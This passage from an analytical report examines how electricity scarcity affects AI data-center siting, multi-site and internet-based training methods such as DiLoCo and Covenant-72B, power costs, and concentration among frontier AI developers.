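| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Loss of typical state tax incentives | $338 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, with 60% passed on to buyers | $172 million |

The site would earn nearly $200 million a month, or over $2 billion a year. In the model, a year's delay costs less than that because most of the revenue arrives later instead of disappearing. That is reasonable for a company renting out chips, but a frontier developer would lose more because its competitors would train better AI models while it waited.

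The paper estimates that a major project takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These are rough medians that exclude early land permitting and planning, and times vary widely within countries. A developer waiting until 2031 in central Ohio, for example, would wait longer than the German median.

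The UAE ranks first in the model and the United States second when the war is left out. A short conflict would put the UAE's returns 1.7% below those of the United States. A long one would put them 7.8% below and drop the UAE to sixth.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend that governments focus on speeding up projects instead of subsidizing them. A government could reform its grid connection queues, support clean on-site power, and offer faster reviews to developers that use clean energy or pay for grid improvements. They also propose a coalition of democracies that would fast-track one another's investments, secure critical minerals and other supplies, and share safety research and rules for reporting incidents.

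These reforms would probably bring more data centers to allied countries, since the paper's evidence on delay is strong. The evidence that hosting data centers would give those countries much influence over frontier AI is weaker. Most tenants able to fill a gigawatt quickly are American, so a faster grid connection in Germany could simply give OpenAI or Microsoft another site.

### What hosting, financing and developing give a country

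A host country can tax a data center, regulate it or cut off its electricity, which could give an authoritarian government power over a foreign developer. But the developer can build its next project elsewhere, and the host country still needs new chips every few years. Hosting can also secure access for local users. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said Stargate UAE will have enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models.

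Financing may give the Gulf more influence than its electricity does. In return for American chips, the UAE agreed to invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States. Its ambassador to Washington says the country has committed $1.4 trillion to the US over ten years, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, building and equipping the 5 GW campus would cost $190 billion, about a seventh of that commitment. However, the $1.4 trillion also covers energy and manufacturing, and the UAE may not invest all that it has pledged.

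G42 and the Emirati investment company MGX have also put money into AI labs. An investor with a small stake shares in the profits but normally can't decide what a developer trains or releases.

Investing in AI companies can also bring them in as tenants. Humain led a $900 million funding round for Luma AI, a Californian company that makes video models, and Luma planned to start using Saudi computing capacity within weeks (Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive*). The round valued Luma at more than $4 billion, so the investors in the round together bought less than a quarter of the company. Money has also flowed the other way, with Microsoft investing $1.5 billion in G42 and getting a seat on its board.

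The UAE also develops its own models, including Jais and K2 Think (Cabral, 2026, *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*). G42's 35,000 approved chips would provide about 89,000 H100-equivalents, slightly fewer than xAI used to train Grok 4 in 2025. OpenAI had almost 20 times as many at the end of that year. G42 could train a capable model with its approved chips, but it would need far more to keep up with the frontier.

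A developer can rent computing capacity, as Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada do from CoreWeave, so its home country doesn't need gigawatts to spare. The French and Canadian governments could pay for more capacity abroad for these companies without waiting for a new power line at home.

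## Training one model across several data centers

A developer that can't get a gigawatt of power at one site may be able to get it across several. In multi-site training, computers in two or more data centers train one model at the same time. The sites must exchange results fast enough to keep their chips busy, which is hard when the model is large and the sites are far apart.

### How sites share a training step

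The usual method is data parallelism, which *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on governing such systems, describes. Every site holds a copy of the whole model, and each training step has four stages:

1. Each site takes a different share of the next batch of training data.
2. It runs the model on that data and calculates an update, called a gradient, which shows how to change every parameter to reduce the model's errors.
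3. The sites exchange their gradients and average them.
4. Every site applies the same average to its copy, so the copies stay identical, and the next step begins.

The exchange involves a lot of data. A model with a trillion parameters, at 2 bytes per value, has 2 terabytes of gradients. If the sites form a ring, each link carries almost twice that, once to add up the gradients and once to pass the averages around. With 8 bits to a byte and a link of 10 terabits per second:

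exchange time = 2 × 2 terabytes × 8 ÷ 10 terabits per second = 3.2 seconds

How much each exchange slows training depends on the length of a training step. A developer can lengthen the steps by using bigger batches, but beyond a certain size extra data barely improves the update. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* puts the steps of a very large training run at about 5 seconds. If the chips sat idle during each exchange, a 3.2-second exchange would add 64% to the training time. Limiting the increase to 5% would require a link of 128 terabits per second. Over an office internet connection of 10 gigabits per second (Gbps), each exchange would take 53 minutes.

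The distance between data centers matters much less than the capacity of the links connecting them. A signal takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer of fiber, so 1,000 km adds only 5 milliseconds. Developers can deal with limited capacity by laying far more fiber between their sites or by making the sites communicate less.

### Dedicated fiber between campuses

GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* reports that Microsoft has linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 700 miles apart. The network has 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber, some new and some repurposed. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* explains that the company built the second site so far from the first because land and power were available there. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) argues that large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of a single facility.

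Microsoft expects the linked sites to finish jobs in weeks that would otherwise take months, but in its account it reports no completed training run across them and no measure of how much time the chips spend waiting.

Google and OpenAI have trained models in more than one data center. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* lists Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4.5 as examples, but the distances between the data centers are not public. Google also split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several buildings. Epoch AI suspects it used two to four buildings close together, drawing about 40 MW in total (range 20 to 200 MW). For comparison, one building at Abilene can draw 147 MW. Gemini 2.5 shows that splitting training across buildings works for a leading model, but not that it works at gigawatt scale or over long distances.

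In a 2025 test, Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart, though a test is easier to run than months of frontier training.

### Epoch AI's 10 GW design

Epoch AI analyzed whether dedicated fiber could support a much larger training run. Its design has 23 sites, not the dozen given in the analysis's subtitle. The sites stretch from Illinois to the Philadelphia area and Georgia, each beside an existing gas plant that is idle much of the time.

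| Part of the design | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Power | 10 GW in total, from plants with about 300 to 800 MW to spare |
| Computers | 51,000 Nvidia cabinets holding about 3.7 million chips |
| Network | A 4,800 km ring carrying 6,000 terabits per second in each direction |
| Model | 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active at a time |
| Training data | 2,000 trillion tokens (pieces of text), in batches of 1.1 billion |
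| Length of run | 100 days |

The training data makes about 1.8 million batches, so each step can last 4.8 seconds. Because traffic travels both ways around the ring, each direction has to carry the gradients only once. They contain 1,152 terabits:

1,152 ÷ 6,000 = 0.19 seconds

The signal's travel time around the ring adds 0.024 seconds, bringing the exchange to about 0.22 seconds. This is less than 5% of a step, so the run takes at most 5 extra days. The delay could be shorter, because the sites can start sending some gradients before they have calculated the rest.

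The network would cost about $410 million, with $290 million for fiber and $120 million for switches. That is less than 1% of the $90 billion Epoch AI budgets for construction, and the Nvidia cabinets would cost another $150 billion.

This is strong evidence that the links between sites are affordable, but weaker evidence that the whole run would work, because Epoch AI assumes engineers have already solved the problem of coordinating the chips inside each data center. The run would need about 50,000 trillion trillion operations, 100 times as many as Grok 4. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that, with present technology, a three-month run can't be efficient beyond 20,000 trillion trillion operations.

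The power supply is also doubtful. The design uses nearly all of the 23 plants' combined spare capacity of 10.03 GW, and Epoch AI concedes that these plants are unlikely to supply that much. Many run mainly when demand peaks, which is when the grid can't spare them. Epoch AI also cites an estimate that the American grid has 76 GW of spare capacity if developers accept cuts to their data centers' power use for 22 hours a year.

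Splitting the load would also not avoid the grid connection queues. Epoch AI reports that requests to connect 200 MW or more take over 55 months to process, and every site in the design exceeds 200 MW.

Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first and to link distant ones only when they have no better option. A single campus has fewer points of failure and needs simpler software, and its owner doesn't need permits for fiber across several states. It can also run future training methods that need more communication. Utilities, however, may prefer several smaller customers in different regions to one enormous customer, because they would lose less if a customer went bankrupt.

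In November 2025, Epoch AI guessed that single-site training would remain the norm for two more years. When it published its 10 GW design, Epoch AI knew of no AI data center with plans for more than 1 GW of off-grid generation, but Texas has now approved 2.6 GW at OpenAI's Shackelford campus alone. Spreading training across sites is therefore less urgent for companies that can build their own power plants.

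### Exchanging updates less often

Sites with slower links can train separately for a while before combining their work. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced the best-known method of this kind at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "distributed low-communication" training. It works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same parameters.
2. Each site takes H "inner" training steps on its own data without contacting the others. It uses AdamW, a standard rule for turning gradients into parameter changes.
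3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with, and the sites average these differences.
4. An "outer" step treats the average difference as a gradient and updates the shared parameters. It uses momentum, which means that part of each previous change carries over into the next.
5. All the sites copy the updated parameters and begin another round.

For k sites, the outer step is:

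average difference = (1/k) × sum over sites of (shared parameters − site's parameters after H steps)

new shared parameters = outer update (shared parameters, average difference)

DiLoCo's eight workers exchanged data every 500 steps, whereas ordinary data parallelism exchanges data at every step. For the same amount of computing, DiLoCo had slightly lower perplexity, a measure of prediction error (15.02 against 15.30). Exchanging data every 1,000 steps raised perplexity by only 2.9% compared with every 50 steps. The models had only 60 to 400 million parameters.

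In the trillion-parameter example, 500 steps of 5 seconds each take about 42 minutes. An exchange limited to 5% of that time can take 125 seconds, so a link of 256 gigabits per second is enough, instead of 128 terabits per second.

The cost is that the copies drift apart between exchanges, and this may get worse with more sites. From results in Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Epoch AI calculates that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the training compute. If every eightfold increase costs the same factor of 1.5:

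compute needed = 1.5^(log₈ of the number of sites)

At 10,000 sites, a developer would need about 6 times as much computing to get the same result. At 23 sites it would need 80% more, while the fiber design adds only a 5% delay. If this extrapolation holds, a company that can afford 10 GW of chips should pay for the fiber.

The original DiLoCo still sends the whole model at once, so it needs a fast link for a short time. Streaming DiLoCo, a later version, reduces the peak bandwidth needed by dividing the parameters into fragments and sending them in turn while the chips keep training.

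Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google published in April 2026, also lets the sites train without waiting for one another. A central program collects fragments from whichever sites are ready, gives more weight to those that have processed more data, and sends back the result. A site that fails can catch up later. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with a 5-billion-parameter model on eight groups of chips. The model averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training. That suggests a smaller loss than the factor of 1.5, at least up to eight sites.

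*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026), Google's announcement, reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four separate American regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbps, more than 20 times faster than conventional methods could. At those speeds, an ordinary exchange of gradients for a model that size would take one to three minutes per step. In a simulation of eight data centers, the new method needed 0.84 Gbps, compared with 198 Gbps for ordinary data parallelism.

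The announcement's reliability claims are less impressive than they first appear. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, Decoupled DiLoCo spent 88% of the cluster's time on useful training. Douillard compares this with 27% for data parallelism, but that version stops whenever a chip fails. In the technical paper, a version that continues with the remaining chips reaches 58%.

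### Training over the internet

Sites that can train together over slow links don't all have to belong to one company. Several groups have used low-communication methods to pool computers that belong to different people. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest completed run with detailed published results, which trained a 72-billion-parameter model of the same name on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could join, and participants received rewards through a blockchain called Bittensor.

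Each participant trained for 30 steps and then sent only the largest changes, one value in every 64, rounded to 2 bits each. This compression made each exchange over 146 times smaller. The participant saved the rest to add to later rounds. To catch participants who copied others' work, software tested whether each participant's changes reduced the model's errors on the data assigned to that participant. An average of 16.9 participants contributed to each round, and at least 70 took part overall.

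Lidin and colleagues report 20 minutes of training followed by 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time. That percentage is hard to reproduce. With 20 participants, each would have to download about 37 gigabytes per round, which takes ten minutes at the stated limit of 500 megabits per second and would leave the chips busy only about two-thirds of the time. The reported figures fit if each of a participant's eight chips had its own 500 megabits per second.

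The table compares the main examples. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Run | Parameters | Hardware | Distance | Time lost to communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | — | About 40 MW in 2–4 buildings (Epoch AI estimate) | Probably nearby | — |
| Nvidia test | 340 billion | Two data centers | 1,000 km | — |
| Google, Decoupled DiLoCo | 12 billion | Sites in four US regions | — | — |
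| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Up to 112 H100s | Across the internet | 18% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | At least 135 B200s on average | Across the internet | 5.5%, as reported |

Other work from 2026 is smaller or less well documented. *Agora* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model whose layers are split across workers, so no participant needs enough memory for the whole model. In *SPICE* (2026), training speed hardly changed when the link slowed from 10 to 1 Gbps, but the larger of its two models had only 551 million parameters. Victor reports in the cryptocurrency newsletter *Bittensor This Week* that the early stage of a 100-billion-parameter run reached over 65% of data-center efficiency. Another of Victor's reports mentions a 176-billion-parameter demonstration on four machines. Neither report shows that a model larger than Covenant-72B has been finished.

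Some groups avoid joint training. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes a 70-day competition on the same branch of Bittensor, in which participants separately tried to improve the current best model. They succeeded in 203 of 2,163 attempts.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as much data, scored 65.6%. *ImportAI 449* (2026) calls Covenant-72B a standard model that would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024.

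It is much further behind in computing. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 0.48 trillion trillion operations

Grok 4, released in mid-2025, took about 500 trillion trillion operations to train, about 1,000 times as many as Covenant-72B. If frontier training compute has kept growing fivefold a year, the gap by the end of 2026 is a factor of about 10,000. Covenant-72B's roughly 135 chips would fit in two cabinets at a gigawatt site.

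Internet-based training runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, faster than frontier runs, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). If both rates held, they would catch up with frontier runs in about five and a half years. Covenant-72B is not evidence that the growth has continued, because it is within the range Epoch AI gave for the largest internet runs of 2025.

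Epoch AI thinks the networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger. The lower end comes from Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins and at its peak could have trained a model like GPT-4 in 100 days. The upper end comes from Bitcoin, whose machines and buildings cost about $30 billion, roughly the price of a gigawatt AI site. Bitcoin reached that size with many miners building large sites, so an AI network that grew the same way would also need gigawatts of power.

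### Who benefits from linked sites

Multi-site training removes the need to get all the power in one place, but the developer still needs as much power in total and as many chips. Google is the most obvious beneficiary because it spreads its chips over many medium-sized sites. Five sites with 330,000 H100-equivalents each, about the limit for any one of them before 2027, would together have more computing capacity than Colossus 2, and Google would not have to wait for a new gigawatt connection.

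An owner of many sites can also use chips that would otherwise be idle. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated this by temporarily raising the number of groups of chips training a 2-billion-parameter model from 4 to as many as 16. The extra groups cut training time by 38%, compared with 20% under ordinary data parallelism. Google's method can also mix chips of different ages in one run, which keeps older data centers useful, but a newcomer has no old data centers or idle chips to add.

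A newcomer could still rent several medium-sized sites. Linking five 200 MW sites around a 1,000 km ring, with a network fast enough to train the trillion-parameter model, would cost about $54 million at Epoch AI's prices, nearly all of it for burying the cable. That is about 0.1% of the $38 billion cost of the gigawatt itself, so the network wouldn't keep the newcomer out.

Smaller sites can avoid some of the rules for large loads. The draft Texas rule exempts sites below 75 MW from its deposits, but a newcomer would need at least 14 such sites to reach a gigawatt. Splitting a project within central Ohio wouldn't help, because the whole area is short of transmission capacity. The newcomer would have to find sites in several regions, and each site would need fiber and a landlord willing to accept the newcomer's credit.

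Linking data centers may increase competition for smaller sites. A 200 MW site is too small for a frontier training run on its own, so a smaller developer might face fewer rival bidders for it. Once large developers can add such a site to a network, they have a reason to bid for it too.

Scattered power is most useful for work that needs little communication between sites, such as serving customers and some parts of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the scores. Remote sites can produce the attempts with a slightly outdated copy of the model while a central site does the training. The INTELLECT-2 project did this over the internet with more than 800 machines, and those producing attempts used four times as much computing as those training. A developer with one large campus can move this work to smaller sites and keep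 the campus for training that needs fast links, but without a large campus it has to accept the extra cost and complexity of linking small sites for its most demanding work.

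## Whether power scarcity reduces the number of frontier developers

A shortage of electricity can slow the whole AI industry without changing how many companies compete at the frontier. It reduces that number only if an organization with the money, chips, staff and customers to compete can't get power in time. Few such cases are known. Scarce power has mostly affected when developers get their computers and what they pay for them, while access to money has had more effect on which companies can compete.

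### Power's share of the cost

A $5 billion private power plant is about 12% of the total cost of a gigawatt site, using Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion for everything else. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* gives older figures of $3.5 billion for a gas plant and $30 billion for everything else, which put the plant at 10%. The research firm Bernstein puts generators and turbines alone at about 6% of a site's cost, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. Transformers and uninterruptible power supplies add about 9%.

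Electricity from the grid is a smaller share of yearly costs. Epoch AI models a 1 GW site that pays 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, uses 71% of its IT power on average and needs 14% more for cooling and other overhead:

1,000,000 kW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 ≈ $590 million a year

The whole site costs about $8.5 billion a year, including depreciation of the chips and buildings and the return on capital. Electricity is about 7% of that total, so tripling its price would add only 14%, which a developer that can afford the chips can usually pay.

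An input that accounts for a small share of the cost can still stop production if a buyer can't get it. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that across the whole AI supply chain, a higher price for one input barely changes the cost of the final product, so the main danger is losing the input. In the case of power, the danger is a delay in getting it.

### What waiting costs

Developers pay a lot to avoid waiting for power. Smaller simple-cycle gas turbines can cost over 50% more than efficient combined-cycle turbines, but normally take 18 to 24 months from order to operation instead of 36 to 48, according to Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025). If faster equipment added 50% to the cost of a $5 billion power plant, the whole site would cost about 6% more and open 18 to 24 months sooner.

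The cost of idle chips further strengthens the case for paying for power. Epoch AI's model spreads the $26 billion cost of a gigawatt's servers and networks over their lives at 24% a year, so leaving them unused for a year wastes about $6.2 billion, which is more than the power plant costs.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November 2025 that the company had chips waiting for buildings with power. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the same shortage among hyperscalers generally and reports waits of up to seven years for power in Northern Virginia. However, some chips are always waiting to be installed. According to Epoch AI, CoreWeave took about three months to install new hardware in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year.

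A company with chips in storage has already solved the problems of capital and chip supply, so a lack of power is holding it back. But Microsoft is an incumbent with many other data centers, and the shortage delayed its growth without removing it from the market. A start-up in the same position would have more trouble, because it would owe money on the chips before it had a model to sell.

### Is the American power problem overstated?

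Epoch AI argued in its December 2025 newsletter that most people exaggerate the power shortage. American electricity supply barely grew for decades, but real prices were also flat, which suggests that demand was weak rather than that the country had lost the ability to build. Epoch AI assumed that AI in the United States would need about 100 GW by 2030 and looked at three main ways to supply it.

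| Source | Potential by 2030 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines | Over 200 GW from GE Vernova and Siemens | Worldwide output, which AI companies must share with other buyers |
| Solar | 200 GW of panels, worth about 40 GW to data centers | Slow grid connections, and no output at night |
| Demand response (cutting power use at peak times) | 76 GW for a 0.25% cut in yearly use, 126 GW for 1% | Untested at this scale |

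The gas figure should be much lower. American customers recently provided about 40% of GE Vernova's revenue and 20% of Siemens's, so perhaps 60 GW of the 200 GW would go to the United States. Grid planners count on about 80% of gas capacity at peak times, which leaves 48 GW. Solar would bring the total to 88 GW, and AI companies would not get all of it. Epoch AI's conclusion therefore depends on demand response, other gas suppliers, or AI companies outbidding other turbine buyers.

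Power is a small share of AI costs, so AI companies can outbid most other customers. Google has agreed to cut its power use in Indiana and Tennessee at peak times. Epoch AI concludes that power shortages will add months, but not years, to construction times.

The best reply is that extra generation doesn't help a data center that can't connect to it. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) agrees that the United States has enough electricity but argues that the grid connection process is the bottleneck. The median new power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. The article treats off-grid power as a temporary solution because grid power is more reliable and, on average, cheaper.

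Evidence from 2026 supports parts of both arguments. OpenAI's Shackelford campus has permits for all the on-site power it needs, while Project Jupiter is still waiting for its power plant and central Ohio is waiting for a new power line. "Months" is a fair estimate for a company with several sites and the cash to buy generators, but it is too optimistic for a company that depends on one grid connection. Anthropic expects American AI to need 50 GW by 2028 and has called supplying it a significant challenge, although the company benefits if governments speed up permits.

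Epoch AI asked whether American AI as a whole can keep growing, not whether power scarcity reduces the number of frontier developers. The industry could keep growing even if all 100 GW went to the same four or five companies.

Works in Progress proposes selling faster connection studies to the highest bidders instead of serving applicants in order. A rich newcomer could then overtake an earlier applicant. A newcomer without money would gain nothing, because the auction would replace some of the delay with a higher price.

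### Who has entered and who has fallen back

The table shows how the main developers get their power. The positions of the first four come from Epoch AI's May 2026 assessment. Agentic coding means software work that a model does largely on its own.

| Developer | Source of power | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic | Rented capacity, increasingly with on-site generation | Ahead in agentic coding |
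| Google DeepMind | Google's own data centers | Behind those two in agentic coding, but still competitive |
| Meta | Its own data centers, plus cloud deals since late 2025 | Spending heavily to catch up |
| DeepSeek | Chinese data centers, including one under construction in Inner Mongolia | Not far behind, with open-weight models |
| xAI/SpaceX | Its own sites, started on gas turbines | Still training Grok, but leasing out much of its capacity |
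| Mistral, Cohere | Rented capacity, including from CoreWeave | Far less known capacity than the leaders |

Scarce power did not keep out xAI, a newcomer with billions of dollars and a high tolerance for legal risk. Among the five developers with the most computing capacity, it is the only one founded since the start of 2023. When its Memphis data center opened in 2024, the site could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, so xAI installed 422 MW of gas turbines, according to Works in Progress. The company started some turbines before it had permits and later imported a whole gas plant from overseas.

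The next newcomer would find this harder, because the largest site now needs more than eight times as much power as in late 2024 and the legal route has narrowed. Holbrook and colleagues explain that the federal exemption for portable engines covers only reciprocating engines, and that a January 2026 rule confirmed that all but the smallest turbines must meet a federal emission standard.

Existing developers have continued to find power. Quartz (2026) reported that Epoch AI expected five one-gigawatt sites to open in 2026, each run by a different company. The forecast was somewhat optimistic, since only three sites had reached a gigawatt by November, even counting the power used for cooling. Still, power scarcity had not limited sites of that size to one or two companies.

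This record includes only companies that tried, so it omits any would-be developer that saw a six-year wait and never started. It can show that power scarcity didn't stop xAI, but not how many others the scarcity discouraged.

### Chips, capital, talent and revenue

Developers with plenty of power have still fallen behind. At the end of 2025, Meta owned more computing capacity than OpenAI rented, though much of it ran recommendation systems. Meta was also short of researchers, and Mark Zuckerberg offered enormous pay packages to recruit them. Google had more computing capacity than anyone else but trailed two smaller companies in agentic coding.

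Inflection, a well-funded start-up, stopped competing to build frontier models in March 2024, when Microsoft hired two of its three founders and most of its staff. Access to electricity had no obvious role in its exit.

Anthropic shows how revenue can help a developer obtain power. Its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and reached $65 billion by the end of July. Investors added $65 billion in May, according to Hindustan Times (2026). That investment would pay for about 1.5 gigawatts of data center capacity with its own power plants. With its revenue and investment, Anthropic could buy generators and rent capacity from almost every large supplier. More computing probably helped increase its revenue too, but Anthropic did not start with the largest power supply.

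Capital is becoming tight even for the richest companies. In June, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. These companies can borrow the difference, but a newcomer has no such cash flow to borrow against, so a shortage of capital would affect it sooner.

Chips are the main limit in China, where developers have more electricity than their good processors can use. In the United States, a developer with enough money has usually been able to buy or rent chips, and reports of chips sitting unused for lack of power suggest that data centers with power were at times scarcer than chips.

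Capital therefore looks like the most common barrier, and power adds a delay that hurts newcomers more than incumbents. Long waits for power also increase the money a newcomer must commit before it earns anything.

### How SpaceX leased Colossus to Anthropic

On May 20, 2026, SpaceX disclosed the terms of its first lease to Anthropic in its IPO filing, which Willison (2026) quotes. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. The fee was lower in May and June 2026 while the capacity came online. Either company can end the agreements with 90 days' notice.

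Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the deal's total value at nearly $45 billion. That includes $43.75 billion for 35 months at full price, plus two months at a reduced fee. Because of the exit clause, Anthropic's firm commitment is only the $3.75 billion that three months' notice costs. The other $40 billion depends on both companies wanting to continue.

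The lease let SpaceX earn income from unused or less valuable capacity. Its AI business had an operating loss of $2.469 billion in one quarter, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* (2026). The full fee brings in $3.75 billion a quarter before the cost of running the sites. Colossus 1 had about 300,000 H100-equivalents, nearly half of the computing capacity Epoch AI estimates xAI was using at the end of 2025.

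Anthropic's lease cost $15 billion a year, more than all the computing it bought in 2025, and Epoch AI suspects that the price included a large premium. By October, Anthropic had expanded the deal, agreeing to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX over terms running into 2029, Hindustan Times reported. The monthly bill should reach about $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. The newspaper did not report any exit terms for the expanded deal.

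The lease is good evidence that a developer can rent power quickly. Anthropic signed in May and began receiving capacity within weeks, without waiting for an interconnection queue or a new power plant. But the capacity went from one frontier developer to another, and SpaceX kept training Grok 5 at Colossus 2, so the number of frontier developers did not change. Very few start-ups could have offered $1.25 billion a month.

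It also suggests that xAI's problem was weak demand. SpaceX had the power, chips and capital, but apparently expected to gain more by serving Anthropic than by using all of the capacity for Grok. Anthropic got the capacity it needed but now depends on a competitor for it. If the 90-day clause still applies, SpaceX could take the capacity back in less time than it takes to build a replacement.

### Measuring concentration

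The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the usual measure of how concentrated a market is. It adds up the squares of every firm's percentage share:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Suppose four firms have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squared market shares, is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, here about 3.3. A monopoly scores 10,000, and US agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

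Akimitsu calculated the index for each layer of the AI supply chain. The last column converts some of the scores into equal-sized firms.

| Layer | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | About 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud platforms | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Leading-edge lithography (printing chip circuits) | 10,000 | 1 |

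On this measure, model developers face far more competition than the firms that supply chip inputs. A bottleneck in packaging or lithography limits the whole industry's chip supply. It reduces the number of developers only if a few buyers get most of the chips, and large customers that order years ahead are well placed to do so.

The 1,150 figure measures which models people use, not who has enough computing capacity to train the next one. Customers could divide their use among a dozen providers even if only four of them could afford a frontier training run.

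Epoch AI's median estimates of developers' computing power allow a rough alternative measure of concentration. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 28% of the five largest developers' combined computing power, Google DeepMind 26%, Anthropic 19%, Meta 16% and SpaceXAI 10%. Those shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 2,200, the same as a market of 4.5 equally sized firms. Moving Colossus 1's capacity from SpaceXAI to Anthropic would raise the index by about 140 points without any developer leaving.

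This result depends heavily on what counts as the market. The market looks highly concentrated if it consists only of the five. If it includes all of the 16 million H100-equivalents probably running worldwide, the five contribute only about 325 points. The higher figure is more relevant to frontier training, since much of the other capacity belongs to owners who have no plans to train a frontier model. Neither figure is evidence that power scarcity causes the concentration, because both measure only its degree.

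### Why a growing market may not admit more firms

In 1991, the economist John Sutton offered an explanation that doesn't depend on scarce inputs. In some industries, the cost of entry is roughly fixed, so a larger market can support more firms. In others, firms choose how much to spend on research or advertising to make their products more attractive. As the market grows, a larger share of it becomes more valuable, so each firm spends more. Sutton called this spending an endogenous sunk cost because competition determines its size.

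A simple model, not Sutton's own, shows how this works. Suppose N developers compete for a pool of profit M, before subtracting what they spend on making better models. If x is a developer's spending on quality, its share of the pool is:

share = x^r ÷ (sum of x^r for all developers)

The number r measures how strongly customers reward quality spending. At r = 1.25, a developer that spends twice as much as a rival gets about 2.4 times as large a share. When every developer chooses the spending that maximizes its profit:

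spending per developer = r × M × (N − 1) ÷ N²

Each developer receives M ÷ N, so they all at least break even only if:

N ≤ r ÷ (r − 1)

At r = 1.25 the limit is five developers, and the formula doesn't include market size. The table compares this with an industry where entry costs a fixed $20 billion.

| Profit pool | Firms with a fixed $20 billion cost | Firms competing on quality | Quality spending per firm |
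|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 5 | 5 | $20 billion |
| $200 billion | 10 | 5 | $40 billion |

If a sixth developer joined the quality contest for the $100 billion pool, each would spend $17.4 billion and receive $16.7 billion, so one would eventually have to leave. If r were 1 or less, there would be no limit on the number of developers, because extra spending would no longer win enough customers to drive rivals out.

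Frontier AI has some of the features Sutton described. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic was on course to double its quarterly compute spending, from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, argues from general economic principles that AI's high development costs and low cost per extra user favor large firms, but nobody has measured r for AI models.

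If Sutton's theory fits, ending the power shortage would not add many frontier developers. The existing ones would use the extra electricity to train larger models, which would make it harder for newcomers to compete. A shortage could help followers if it stopped the leaders from outspending them, but only if it limited everyone equally. The leaders have been getting around it by buying generators and renting each other's data centers.

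### Do open-weight followers count?

The best counterevidence comes from companies with much less computing power. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months. If a few gigawatts were needed to make a competitive model, developers such as DeepSeek should be much further behind.

If training compute alone determined progress, a small developer would lag further behind. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, or 1.7-fold every four months. A developer with a tenth of the leaders' training compute would therefore be about 17 months behind if it used its chips no better than they had. To stay within four months, open-weight developers need more than half of the leaders' training compute or better methods. Better methods are the more likely explanation for Chinese developers, who are short of chips, and followers can learn from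 what the leaders have already shown to work.

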